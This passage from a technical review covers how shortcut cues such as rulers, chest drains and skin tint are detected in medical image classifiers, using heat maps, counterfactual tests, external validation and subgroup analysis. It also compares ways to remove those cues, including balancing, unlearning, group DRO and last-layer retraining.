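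| Knee X-rays | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee X-rays | Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps often highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence of a shortcut. None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background. People also have to check images that contain the tag, since a map can't highlight it otherwise.

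Adebayo and colleagues next asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some participants that the classifier might rely on spurious cues. Besides heat maps, they tested concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a feature the user names, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

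| Explanation | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: normal model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers concluded that no tool worked for people who had not been warned, because those people never clearly rejected the faulty model. This standard is strict, since heat maps and concept scores lowered the model's rating by a point and so may have helped a little. Participants rejected the model only when they had both a warning and concept scores, which work only if someone names the suspected cue in advance.

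*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It scores explanation methods differently and argues that some may work even for unknown cues.

### An audit of five skin-cancer systems

Skin images are hard to explain with heat maps because colour, texture and pattern overlap in the same place. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, tried three kinds of heat map on a melanoma classifier and learned little except that the classifier might focus on the lesion. They then used counterfactual images, which are versions of a photograph altered to change a system's answer.

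They audited five systems:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of the 2017 Stanford network from its original training data
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe
- Scanoma, a phone app
- Smart Skin Cancer Detection, another phone app
- a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition

For each system, the researchers trained a network called a generator to redraw a photograph so that the system's score crossed its threshold. The generator also had to keep the picture realistic and be able to turn it back into something close to the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The result was a pair of pictures of the same lesion, one that the system classified as benign and one as malignant.

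Two dermatologists independently examined pairs of pictures based on 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs. They didn't know which system a pair came from or which picture the system had classified as malignant. They recorded which picture looked more like melanoma and every difference they could describe.

The most common difference for every system was the darkness of the lesion. Darker lesions usually got a more malignant score, which matches how doctors judge them. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type its training data did not include. Other medically sensible cues included irregular pigment networks, the number of colours and a blue-white veil over the lesion.

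The dermatologists also found many cues outside the lesion.

| Change in the picture | Effect on the systems |
|---|---|
| Pinker overall tint | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma |
| More hair | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in ordinary photographs |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | More benign or more malignant, depending on the system |
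| More prominent skin grooves | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in ordinary photographs, most often for the competition model |

Not all of these cues are clearly wrong. Brown spots can be a sign of sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma. The tint is harder to defend, because it can depend on the camera or the lighting. In *More than skin deep*, an Allen School article about the published audit, DeGrave called the influence of image colour one of the "spurious associations that we would not want".

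The researchers also tested all five systems on 282 images from Stanford clinics that weren't in any system's training data, and none performed satisfactorily. This doesn't show that spurious cues were to blame, because the set had more varied skin tones, rarer conditions and probably more difficult lesions than the other collections.

Scanoma's outputs best matched the dermatologists' judgments about which picture in a pair looked malignant, but other systems classified lesions more accurately, so a system can respond to sensible features and still classify poorly.

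### What generated pairs can prove

A generator can mislead if it changes something that the classifier ignores. To check for this, DeGrave and colleagues trained a classifier on images without red dots, then trained generators on images in which every melanoma had one. An earlier generator design altered the dot, which would have wrongly suggested that the classifier used it. The design used in the audit did not alter the dot. This is reassuring, though the check covered only one artificial cue.

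They also tested the pink tint without a generator, by shifting the colours of 20,260 images with a formula. DeepDerm's scores moved towards benign by up to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Scanoma's moved towards malignant, as the pairs had suggested. The researchers could not reliably change most of the other cues one at a time, so the evidence for those is weaker.

The darker surrounding skin could mean that the systems give higher malignancy scores to people with dark skin, or that they respond to shadows and camera settings. A generator can change skin tone and these imaging conditions together, so the image pairs can't distinguish between the two explanations.

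The number of pairs with a given difference also does not measure how strongly that cue affects a system. The cue may just be common or easy to see, while doctors may overlook a subtle change that has a large effect. The method reveals little about objects that rarely appear in the chosen photographs, and the researchers give patches as an example. Finding no problem would therefore not rule out reliance on a colour chart.

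Generated images have since become more realistic. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images, eye specialists could hardly tell generated images from real ones. Realism makes a pair of images easier to interpret, but a realistic image can still contain a change that the classifier ignores.

### Comparing heat maps across a whole dataset

Achara and colleagues developed their method, OSCAR, for cues that people can't see, such as the signs of sex in a brain scan. It uses three models: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by importance in each model's heat maps, and combines the rankings across the test set.

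If the audited model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the sex model by more than their shared resemblance to the balanced model would explain. A partial correlation measures this:

r = (r_AS − r_AB × r_SB) / √[(1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_SB²)],

where A is the audited model, S the sex model and B the balanced model, and r_AS is the correlation between the rankings of A and S. With invented values of 0.6 for r_AS, 0.7 for r_AB and 0.5 for r_SB, the result is 0.40. If r_AS were 0.35, the result would be zero, and the resemblance would be no reason to suspect a shortcut.

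In tests on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, OSCAR's correlations tracked how strongly the attribute and the label were linked in the training data. They were also stable when the researchers repeated the training or split the data differently. Reducing the influence of the regions OSCAR identified narrowed the performance gaps between groups. But OSCAR requires labels for the suspected attribute, so it can show where a model may be using an attribute such as sex but can't find a cue that nobody has recorded. Two models may also use the same region for different reasons.

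### An AI agent that reviews a model's features

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a language model to search for suspicious cues. They used 1,152 chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. A pretrained network turned each image into lists of numbers. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then broke these lists down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

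The researchers kept 120 of the 12,288 features, choosing those that best separated patients with a collapsed lung from other patients. They asked Claude Opus 5.5, which was given no drain labels, to describe each feature and rate how spurious it was from 0 to 10. It rated 38 features at 8 or higher. Some of these responded to drains, and others to heart-monitor leads, printed text or the borders of the image.

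The researchers then trained new classifiers with a penalty for relying on the suspicious features. They measured worst-group accuracy, a classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of disease and drain. It was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the training data were balanced for drains. Several classifiers trained with the agent's help reached at least 56.0%, which is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the agent's descriptions alone.

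The test was small, with 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. Even 56.0% is a poor result for a yes-or-no question. The search also had some hints, since the prompt mentioned medical equipment and the agent's features were used to sort a separate set of 600 X-rays that the researchers had already balanced using drain labels. A hospital that had never thought of drains would not have such a set.

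### When an explanation counts as evidence

A highlighted tag is weaker evidence that a network relies on it if the tool also often highlights tags that networks ignore. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a network relies on a tag. If the tool highlights the tag in 90% of networks that rely on it and 60% of those that don't, a highlighted tag raises the chance only to 27%. If the tool highlighted the tag in just 5% of networks that don't rely on it, the chance would rise to 82%.

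A developer can estimate these rates by planting a cue, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and checking whether the tool distinguishes networks that use it from networks that don't. Without such a check, a highlighted tag mainly gives the developer a reason to remove the tag and see whether the prediction changes. The copyright tag became convincing evidence of a shortcut only when Lapuschkin and colleagues removed it and the prediction changed.

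A heat map that shows no wrong cue is even weaker evidence, because the cue may be a tint with no particular location in the image, or it may be missing from the images that someone chose to inspect. Such a map is reassuring only about the kinds of cue that the tool has already found in networks known to use them.

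## Tests that change the cue, the place or the group

A heat map can suggest which cue a network relies on, but developers learn more by changing the test conditions and measuring how the results change. They can go beyond an ordinary held-out test by editing the suspected cue, trying the network at a new hospital, or scoring it separately on different groups of patients.

### Fifteen kidney models with nearly the same score

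In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary choices, such as the seed, a number that determines the random starting weights, determine which of these models a developer gets. The researchers trained the same kind of model several times with different seeds and confirmed that the held-out scores were close. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe one kind of behaviour.

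One of their examples is a deep network that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. They used the hospital records of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients to train and test 15 models, with five random seeds for each of three network designs. Scores on the held-out records ranged only from 34.59 to 36.61, on a measure that is higher when a model catches more true cases with fewer false alarms.

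Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Most patients had a routine morning test, while those who needed closer monitoring often had extra tests later. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours, but the rate was 6.2% among patients tested between midnight and 6 a.m. and 9.2% among those tested between 6 p.m. and midnight. A model could therefore use the time of a blood test as a sign of how worried the doctors were.

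D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed the blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell by only about a point, to between 33.46 and 35.21. But two models that differed only in their random seed changed different decisions. When the researchers moved early-morning records to the afternoon, one model changed 1,794 decisions and the other 1,970, and only 526 of these changes were the same. The models relied on the timing and choice of tests in different ways, and this difference did not show in their held-out scores.

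This is good evidence that the models differed, but weaker evidence that the difference would harm patients. The test data contained about 333,000 early-morning creatinine measurements, so well under 1% of the decisions changed. The altered information also had some medical relevance, since kidney function varies over the day and the other blood tests partly reflect a patient's health.

If a ruler improves a network's held-out score, stopping the network from using it lowers that score. In an underspecified problem, however, a better rule scores just as well, so the developer can choose it without lowering the score. For example, a kidney model trained without the time of day scored 36.8, slightly higher than the other 15 models.

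The researchers found the same pattern in 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that they had trained to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions were about equally accurate, but they differed in how closely their gender associations for occupations tracked the actual share of women in those occupations. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

A stress-test result therefore applies to one trained copy of a model, and a developer has to repeat the test after retraining. Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that the model will pass another, because D'Amour and colleagues usually found little correlation between results on different tests.

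### Changing only the cue

In a counterfactual test, the developer leaves the trained model and its threshold alone and edits only the suspected cue in each input. Two numbers summarise the result:

mean change = (1/n) × Σ [f(x′) − f(x)]

flip rate = number of pairs with different decisions / n,

where n is the number of pairs, f(x) is the model's score for the original and f(x′) is its score for the edited version.

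Suppose a model gives four moles scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80, and adding a ruler raises these to 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.85. The mean change is 0.10. At a threshold of 0.5, one of the four decisions flips. At a threshold of 0.7, none flips, even though the ruler affects the scores just as much. As in the name-swap tests, changes in opposite directions cancel out in the mean. Flips also need to be counted separately for cancers and harmless moles.

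A developer also needs to know how much the model's answers change when nothing important has changed. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, measured this for melanoma classifiers that had matched or beaten dermatologists on standard measures. They rotated and mirrored the photographs and altered the brightness and contrast. These changes led to false alarms or missed melanomas for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set. (They did not test zoom, but they cite an earlier study in which changing the zoom altered another network's predictions.)

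Most score changes were tiny, with a median of 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the flips probably involved lesions already close to the threshold. A lesion counted as unstable if even one altered version got a different answer, so trying more versions would tend to raise the percentage.

Training had included rotated and brightened images, a standard way to make networks less sensitive to such changes. Averaging a network's predictions over several altered copies of a test image did not improve its AUC.

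Of 79 lesions that staff had photographed more than once for remote consultations, 24 (30%) got inconsistent answers across photographs. The photographs differed in both angle and magnification, so this test did not isolate the effect of a single change, but it is closer to what would happen in a clinic.

These results don't demonstrate a shortcut, because nothing suggests that a mole's orientation predicted cancer in the training data, but they do provide a baseline for tests of real cues. If rotating the pictures flips 16% of a network's decisions and adding a ruler flips 18%, the ruler may have no special effect. Adding an irrelevant object the same size as the ruler is a similar control, since any unfamiliar object may change a network's decisions, as the colour-chart experiment suggested.

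Counterfactual tests are easy to run because they need no new patients and work on commercial products whose inner workings are secret. But someone has to suspect the cue first, and some cues are hard to edit. Removing the traces that a scanner leaves across a whole X-ray is harder than pasting a ruler into a photograph.

### Changing the place or the device

Testers can run an external validation without first identifying a cue the model might rely on. They fix the model and its threshold in advance, then collect cases from a new site. Ideally, they include every eligible patient rather than only those with good photographs, and someone who has not seen the model's answers establishes the diagnosis.

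Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested Moleanalyzer-pro, the product from the scale-bar experiment, in two Australian primary-care clinics that specialise in skin cancer. Experienced doctors photographed 373 lesions they suspected were melanoma, then removed them for laboratory examination. The doctors looked up the network's score only after the consultation, so it could not influence them.

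| Network's answer | Melanoma | Not melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 72 | 120 |
| Not suspicious | 42 | 139 |

The network correctly flagged 72 of 114 melanomas (a sensitivity of 63.2%) and correctly cleared 139 of 259 other lesions (a specificity of 53.7%). Its AUC was 0.615 at one clinic and 0.602 at the other, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The chance that one of these lesions was a melanoma was 31% before the network scored it. A suspicious score raised that chance to 38%, and an unsuspicious one lowered it to 23%, which is still far too high to leave a lesion in place.

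American and European studies of the same device had reported sensitivities of 81.6% to 97.1% and specificities of 78.8% to 88.9%. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of lesions. An expert had already found every lesion in the Australian study suspicious, so the study left out the moles that are easiest to recognize as benign. The melanomas were also at an early stage. Of the 114, 85 had not grown beyond the outermost layer of skin, and none of the others was more than 1 mm thick.

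Miller and colleagues suggest that the training images may not suit all skin types. Their study could not test this, and almost all their patients had lighter skin, which is also the most common in public image collections. They also did not check whether scale bars or ink had affected the scores. The results are a good reason not to rely on the network in these clinics, but they do not explain why it did badly.

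The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes another large drop in accuracy. The best algorithm in a 2019 skin-image competition scored 82.0% on familiar kinds of image but 58.8% on a set designed to be more like clinical practice. Both scores are balanced accuracy, which gives each diagnosis equal weight. Diagnoses absent from the training data were particularly difficult.

A drop in performance is easier to interpret when only the device changes. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on these images than on the standard test set. A hospital that buys a new camera therefore can't assume that a published result for the same network design applies to its own copy.

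A model's confidence scores are no substitute for such a test. On one set of photographs from remote consultations, the confidence scores of Young and colleagues' main classifier implied an accuracy of 90.7%, but its actual accuracy was only 77.2%. Phuntsho and colleagues found evidence about calibration or uncertainty in only 10 of the 705 studies of adapted medical models they reviewed.

Some systems pass these tests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a mammography system maintained its performance across 115,973 cases from five screening services. It detected more cancers than the first human reader (9.33 against 7.54 per 1,000 women), but it would also have called back more women for further checks (6.5% against 5.5%).

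External validation is slow and expensive. Miller and colleagues took three years to collect 373 lesions, each of which needed a biopsy. External validation can also miss a model's reliance on any cue that works equally well at the new site, such as a chest drain.

### Comparing groups of patients

A subgroup test needs no new site. The developer divides the test cases into groups, such as skin tones or X-rays with and without a drain, and calculates the accuracy in each. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these figures:

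worst-group accuracy = minimum over all groups of (correct answers in the group / cases in the group).

Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, 50 of them from a small group. The model classifies 25 of those 50 correctly, and 925 of the other 950. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but its accuracy in the small group is 50%, no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question.

The estimate for the small group is also imprecise. With 25 right answers out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 63%. If the whole test set had only 200 cases, the group would have about ten, and five right answers would give an interval from about 24% to 76%. To narrow the interval to five percentage points either side of the estimate, the developer would need about 385 cases from the group, which would take a random sample of about 7,700. Sensitivity is even harder to measure, because it is calculated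 only from patients who have cancer. If 10% of the 50 patients have cancer, the estimate depends on five people.

Testing many groups creates the opposite risk, a false alarm. If a model is truly 95% accurate in each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 cases, there is a better than even chance that at least one group will score 88% or lower. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* recommends choosing the groups in advance and reporting the uncertainty for each.

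Such differences are hard to interpret, as tests across skin tones show. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues tested leading models on Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of photographs with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses and a wide range of skin tones. The AUCs were 29% to 40% lower than in the models' original tests, a drop that would take an AUC of 0.90 to between 0.54 and 0.64. The team's later paper, *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), reports that the models were particularly weak on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Dermatologists also did worse on such images, which matters because they often supply the training labels.

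The 29% to 40% drop can't be attributed to skin tone alone, because the new images also came from a different source and included more uncommon diseases. Comparing results on these images with the original tests is therefore partly an external validation. A subgroup test has to compare light and dark skin within the new set, with a similar mix of diseases in both groups.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*. They trained simple classifiers on the outputs of four pretrained image networks, which they left unchanged. On Diverse Dermatology Images, where the diagnoses were broadly similar across skin tones, the gap between the best and worst groups was 10 to 18 points, but the worst group varied by network. A network trained on skin cancers did worst on the lightest skin, while a general-purpose one did worst on the darkest.

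Unfamiliar diseases had a much larger effect. On a second set, mostly of conditions other than cancer, the cancer network's balanced accuracy fell from 62% to 21%. Guessing among the seven categories would give about 14%.

This suggests that more images of dark skin would not fix the problem if the training data still lacked common conditions such as eczema. It doesn't show that skin tone is unimportant. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, and the 95% confidence interval for the cancer network's gap ran from 3 to 28 points. The gap between the best and worst groups can't be negative, so chance alone would produce a gap. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, estimates that AUCs are 0.07 lower for darker skin. That difference is worth correcting but much smaller than the drop in the 2021 paper.

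D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model for skin conditions, changing only the random seed, and compared their accuracy by skin type. For one of the darker types, with 798 test images, accuracy varied between copies by more than sampling noise would easily explain (p = 0.03). The researchers call this result exploratory, but it suggests that one copy of a model could look fairer than another with the same design and training data.

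A subgroup test also depends on good labels for the groups. Researchers usually record skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which is based on how skin reacts to sunlight. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out that the scale was not designed as a general measure of skin tone. Other groups have no labels until someone makes them, which can require an expert, as it did for the chest drains.

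### Matching the test to the fault

The faults in the earlier cases would show up in different tests.

| Fault | Change only the cue | Change the place | Compare groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A melanoma network relies on rulers | Likely to reveal it | Reveals it if the new clinic uses rulers differently | Reveals it if someone has labelled the rulers |
| An X-ray network relies on chest drains | Reveals it if someone can edit out the drains | Likely to miss it, since other hospitals use drains too | Reveals it if someone has labelled the drains |
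| An X-ray network recognises the hospital | Difficult, because the traces cover the whole image | Likely to reveal it | Reveals it if someone scores each hospital separately |
| A hiring model copies unfair decisions | Reveals a direct response to names, if someone swaps them | May miss it if the new employer has similar habits | May miss it, because the unfair decisions count as correct |

The problem in the last row is in the labels, so comparing a system's output with them cannot solve it. An employer would also have to compare selection rates between groups and find a separate measure of who was qualified.

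### What a randomised trial adds

Unlike these tests, which measure what a model does with a set of cases, a randomised trial measures what happens to people when doctors use the model. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

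Because the trial assigned women to groups at random, their ages, clinics and scanners should have been similar on average, so any large difference in results is likely to come from the AI and the way radiologists used it. The trial also counted interval cancers, which screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. A study that follows up only suspicious scans would not find these cancers.

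| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and false alarms did not increase. The 12% fall in interval cancers was not significant, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result was narrowly within that limit.

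These figures imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without it, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may still help some of the women, but the rise in sensitivity alone does not show how many.

This is much stronger evidence than a high AUC on stored images, but it does not show which cues the software used. If the software relied on something peculiar to the Swedish scanners, that could have contributed to the benefit in the trial but would not help in another country. Radiologists may also have corrected some of the software's mistakes, just as attentive drivers correct lane errors. If so, the result might not hold in a clinic where staff are busier or trust the software more.

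Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and levels of breast density. For women with extremely dense breasts, it was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). This is reassuring for the groups the researchers compared, but it doesn't show whether AI also improves sensitivity in groups that nobody recorded.

Trials are also slow. This one began in April 2021, and its main results appeared in January 2026. A developer may release several versions of its software in that time, and each could rely on different cues.

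Even a trial of this size could miss a rare shortcut. Suppose a mark appears on one in 1,000 mammograms and makes the software overlook any cancer. About 53 women in the AI group would have had the mark. At the trial's rate of about eight cancers per 1,000 women, the expected number of cancers among them is less than one. A researcher who suspected the mark could instead add it to 500 stored mammograms with known cancers and see the fault without recruiting any patients.

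## Removing a shortcut once it is known

Once a test shows that a network relies on a misleading cue, such as a ruler in a photo of a mole, a developer can change the training images, the training objective or the finished network. Most of these repairs need someone to label which training images contain the cue, and several make the network worse at something else.

### Changing the training images

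Cropping removes a cue that lies beside the lesion, and it sharply reduced false alarms in the Heidelberg experiment with surgical ink. But *Skin Deep Unlearning* notes that an experienced dermatologist has to do the cropping to avoid losing important information, which makes it slow and expensive. Cropping also can't remove a hair or a ruler that lies across the lesion.

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, replaced everything outside the lesion with the matching pixels of an average training image. The AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.815 on images from the ISIC archive, and from 0.835 to 0.771 on the Atlas. Some of this loss is intended, because background cues had inflated the scores. But the surrounding skin can also carry information useful for diagnosis, and it is unclear how much of the loss came from removing it.

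Balancing keeps every image and changes how often the network trains on it. In the worked example at the start, 400 malignant photographs had a ruler and 100 did not, while 50 benign ones had a ruler and 450 did not. If the network trains on each of the 100 four times, each of the 50 nine times and the rest once, half the training examples in each class have a ruler, and the ruler no longer predicts cancer. This works only if the data include every combination of diagnosis and object. No malignant image in the ISIC archive had a colour chart, so a developer would have no such images to repeat.

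A developer can create the missing combinations by editing images. In *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026), a program used heat maps to estimate where each lesion was, then repainted the surrounding skin in textured tones from very light to deep brown. The researchers trained a network on both the original and repainted images, then placed 150 lesions on six backgrounds. Changing the background altered the diagnosis in 19.8% of cases for an ordinary network and 5.4% for the one trained with repainted images. Accuracy on unedited images was 84.8% without that training and 83.6% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

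Editing images to remove a shortcut can easily create a new one. An earlier version of the program filled the background with one flat colour, and the resulting network was 78.7% accurate on ordinary images but only 56.4% on images with swapped backgrounds. Random textures that did not resemble skin worked as well as realistic ones, so the benefit seems to come from varying the background. The method needs no labels for artefacts, although the researchers set the program to ignore the upper right corner, where rulers often appeared.

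### Penalising reliance on a marked region

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, left the images alone and changed what training rewards. Their network minimises

total loss = prediction error + λ × Σ |β(region) − target|,

where β(region) is the marked region's contribution to the output, the target is zero for a region that should not matter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate β, the method splits the values in each layer into a part that comes from the region and a part that comes from everything else.

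As an invented example, suppose λ is 0.5. A network with a prediction error of 0.30 that gets a contribution of 0.4 from a colour chart has a total loss of 0.50. A network that ignores the chart has a larger prediction error of 0.35 but a total loss of only 0.35, so training favours the second network.

The researchers applied this to the colour charts in the ISIC archive. To avoid labelling the charts by hand, they used a program that marked areas whose colour differed greatly from typical light skin. But the same rule might mark a dark-skinned patient's skin as an artefact.

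On images without charts, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving the images with charts out of the training data gave 0.88, so the penalty was barely better than a much easier remedy. An older penalty, based on gradients, lowered the AUC to 0.75, though memory limits had kept the researchers from tuning it properly. The archive had no images of melanomas with a chart, so these results don't show whether the repaired network would still miss a melanoma when a chart is present.

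### Training a network to discard the artefact

In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried to remove information about ink and rulers from inside the network. The early layers turn a photograph into a list of numbers. One classifier uses the list to predict cancer, and a second uses it to predict whether the photograph contains a ruler. The second classifier learns to minimise its own error, while the early layers learn to minimise

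cancer error − μ × ruler error,

where μ sets how much the ruler matters. The early layers therefore improve when the list helps to find cancer and when it stops helping to find rulers. A variant pushes the ruler classifier's answer towards 50% for every photograph, since a classifier that was always wrong would still reveal the ruler.

The commercial network from the Heidelberg experiments was not available for retraining, so the researchers trained their own networks to have a similar fault. They took a public image collection, removed harmless lesions that had ink markings, and added many copies of the malignant lesions that had them. They then did the same for images with rulers. They tested the networks on the 130 Heidelberg lesions.

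| Test images | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, best unlearning method |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions without ink | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Same lesions with ink | 0.902 | 0.957 |
| Lesions without rulers | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Same lesions with rulers | 0.831 | 0.958 |

Unlearning removed about three-fifths of the harm from ink and three-quarters of the harm from rulers, without reducing performance on clean images. The figures in the table slightly overstate the benefit, because a different method worked best for each artefact, and one of the three methods raised the AUC on images with ink to only 0.917. Someone also had to label the rulers by hand in a collection of 35,574 images.

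Bissoto and colleagues had got much weaker results from one of the same methods. They labelled seven artefacts, including hair, gel bubbles and dark corners, and tried to make a network unlearn all seven. In their deliberately harsh test, artefacts that predicted cancer in the training images predicted a harmless lesion in the test images, and vice versa. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.447, worse than guessing. Unlearning raised it only to 0.514, and erasing the background raised it to 0.624. They concluded that current methods were "not ready to solve the bias issue".

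The same network did benefit on less extreme tests. Its AUC rose from 0.722 to 0.760 on the Atlas's dermoscopic images and from 0.658 to 0.682 on its ordinary photographs. Erasing the background worked better on the more extreme test, but it lowered the dermoscopic AUC to 0.705.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that removing seven artefacts at once makes it impossible to tell whether some of the seven classifiers interfered with the others. The criticism is fair, but real collections also contain many artefacts at once. Unlearning seems able to weaken one clearly labelled cue, but the evidence that it can do this for all the artefacts in a dataset is poor.

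### Giving the worst group more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a network can neglect a small group, such as melanomas without rulers. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe a method called group DRO, which instead minimises

the largest value, over all groups, of (average error in the group).

One method gives more importance during training to the groups with the highest error. On its own, it failed with large networks, which can fit every training example perfectly. The training error is then close to zero in every group, so the method has nothing left to correct, even though the network still does badly on new examples from the small groups. Limiting the size of the network's weights more strictly, or stopping training early, solved this problem and raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to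 40 percentage points.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a cheaper method:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Collect a small set of images with equal numbers from every group.
3. Discard the last layer, which combines the network's features into a decision, and keep the other layers fixed.
4. Fit a new last layer to the balanced set, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

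"Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" describes a method that retrains only a network's final layer, using data in which the groups are balanced so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. It was tested on pictures of land birds and waterbirds, where 95% of the training pictures showed the bird against a matching background. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce its error on the worst-performing group, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%.

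The method works because a network can learn the right features and still give them too little weight. One network, trained only on birds with matching backgrounds, scored 38.4% in its worst group. It reached 94% once the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. But with the stacked images of digits and photographs, where the digit always gave the answer, a new last layer could not recover good performance from the photographs.

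### A repaired skin classifier with more false alarms

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on the ISIC colour charts in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They created the missing group by pasting charts onto some melanoma images, then retrained the last layer on 60 images from each of the four groups.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
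|---|---|---|
| Benign, no chart | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with chart | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no chart | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, chart pasted in | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| All | 90.1% | 87.4% |

In a clinic with 20 cancers among 1,000 patients and no charts in its images, this repair would cut missed cancers from about 7 to 3 but raise false alarms from about 56 to 218. Much of that change resembles the effect of lowering the classifier's threshold, since the average of sensitivity and specificity on images without charts rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%.

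The pasted charts may also have become a new cue. After the repair, the network recognised far more melanomas with a chart than without one. Every chart on a melanoma was pasted, both in the retraining images and in the test, so the new layer could have learned to associate pasted charts with cancer. The original network caught about 65% of melanomas with or without a chart, so these charts had not caused the missed cancers that Nauta and colleagues measured.

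Le and colleagues found that some of the network's individual features responded to the lesion in ordinary images but to the chart when an image contained one. A new last layer can change the weight of such a feature, but it can't separate the feature's response to the lesion from its response to the chart.

### Which repairs work best in 2026

Müller and Berens compared several repairs on the chest X-rays in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. Besides balancing and unlearning, they tested penalties that split the network's internal values into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the patient's sex. The network minimises

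prediction error + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how much one part reveals about the other and is zero if they are independent. The researchers used several versions of D, including distance correlation and mutual information.

| Repair | AUC, standard test | AUC, link between sex and disease reversed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 6 minutes |
| Balancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 2 minutes |
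| Unlearning | 0.83 | 0.64 | 19 minutes |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 14 minutes |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 3 minutes |
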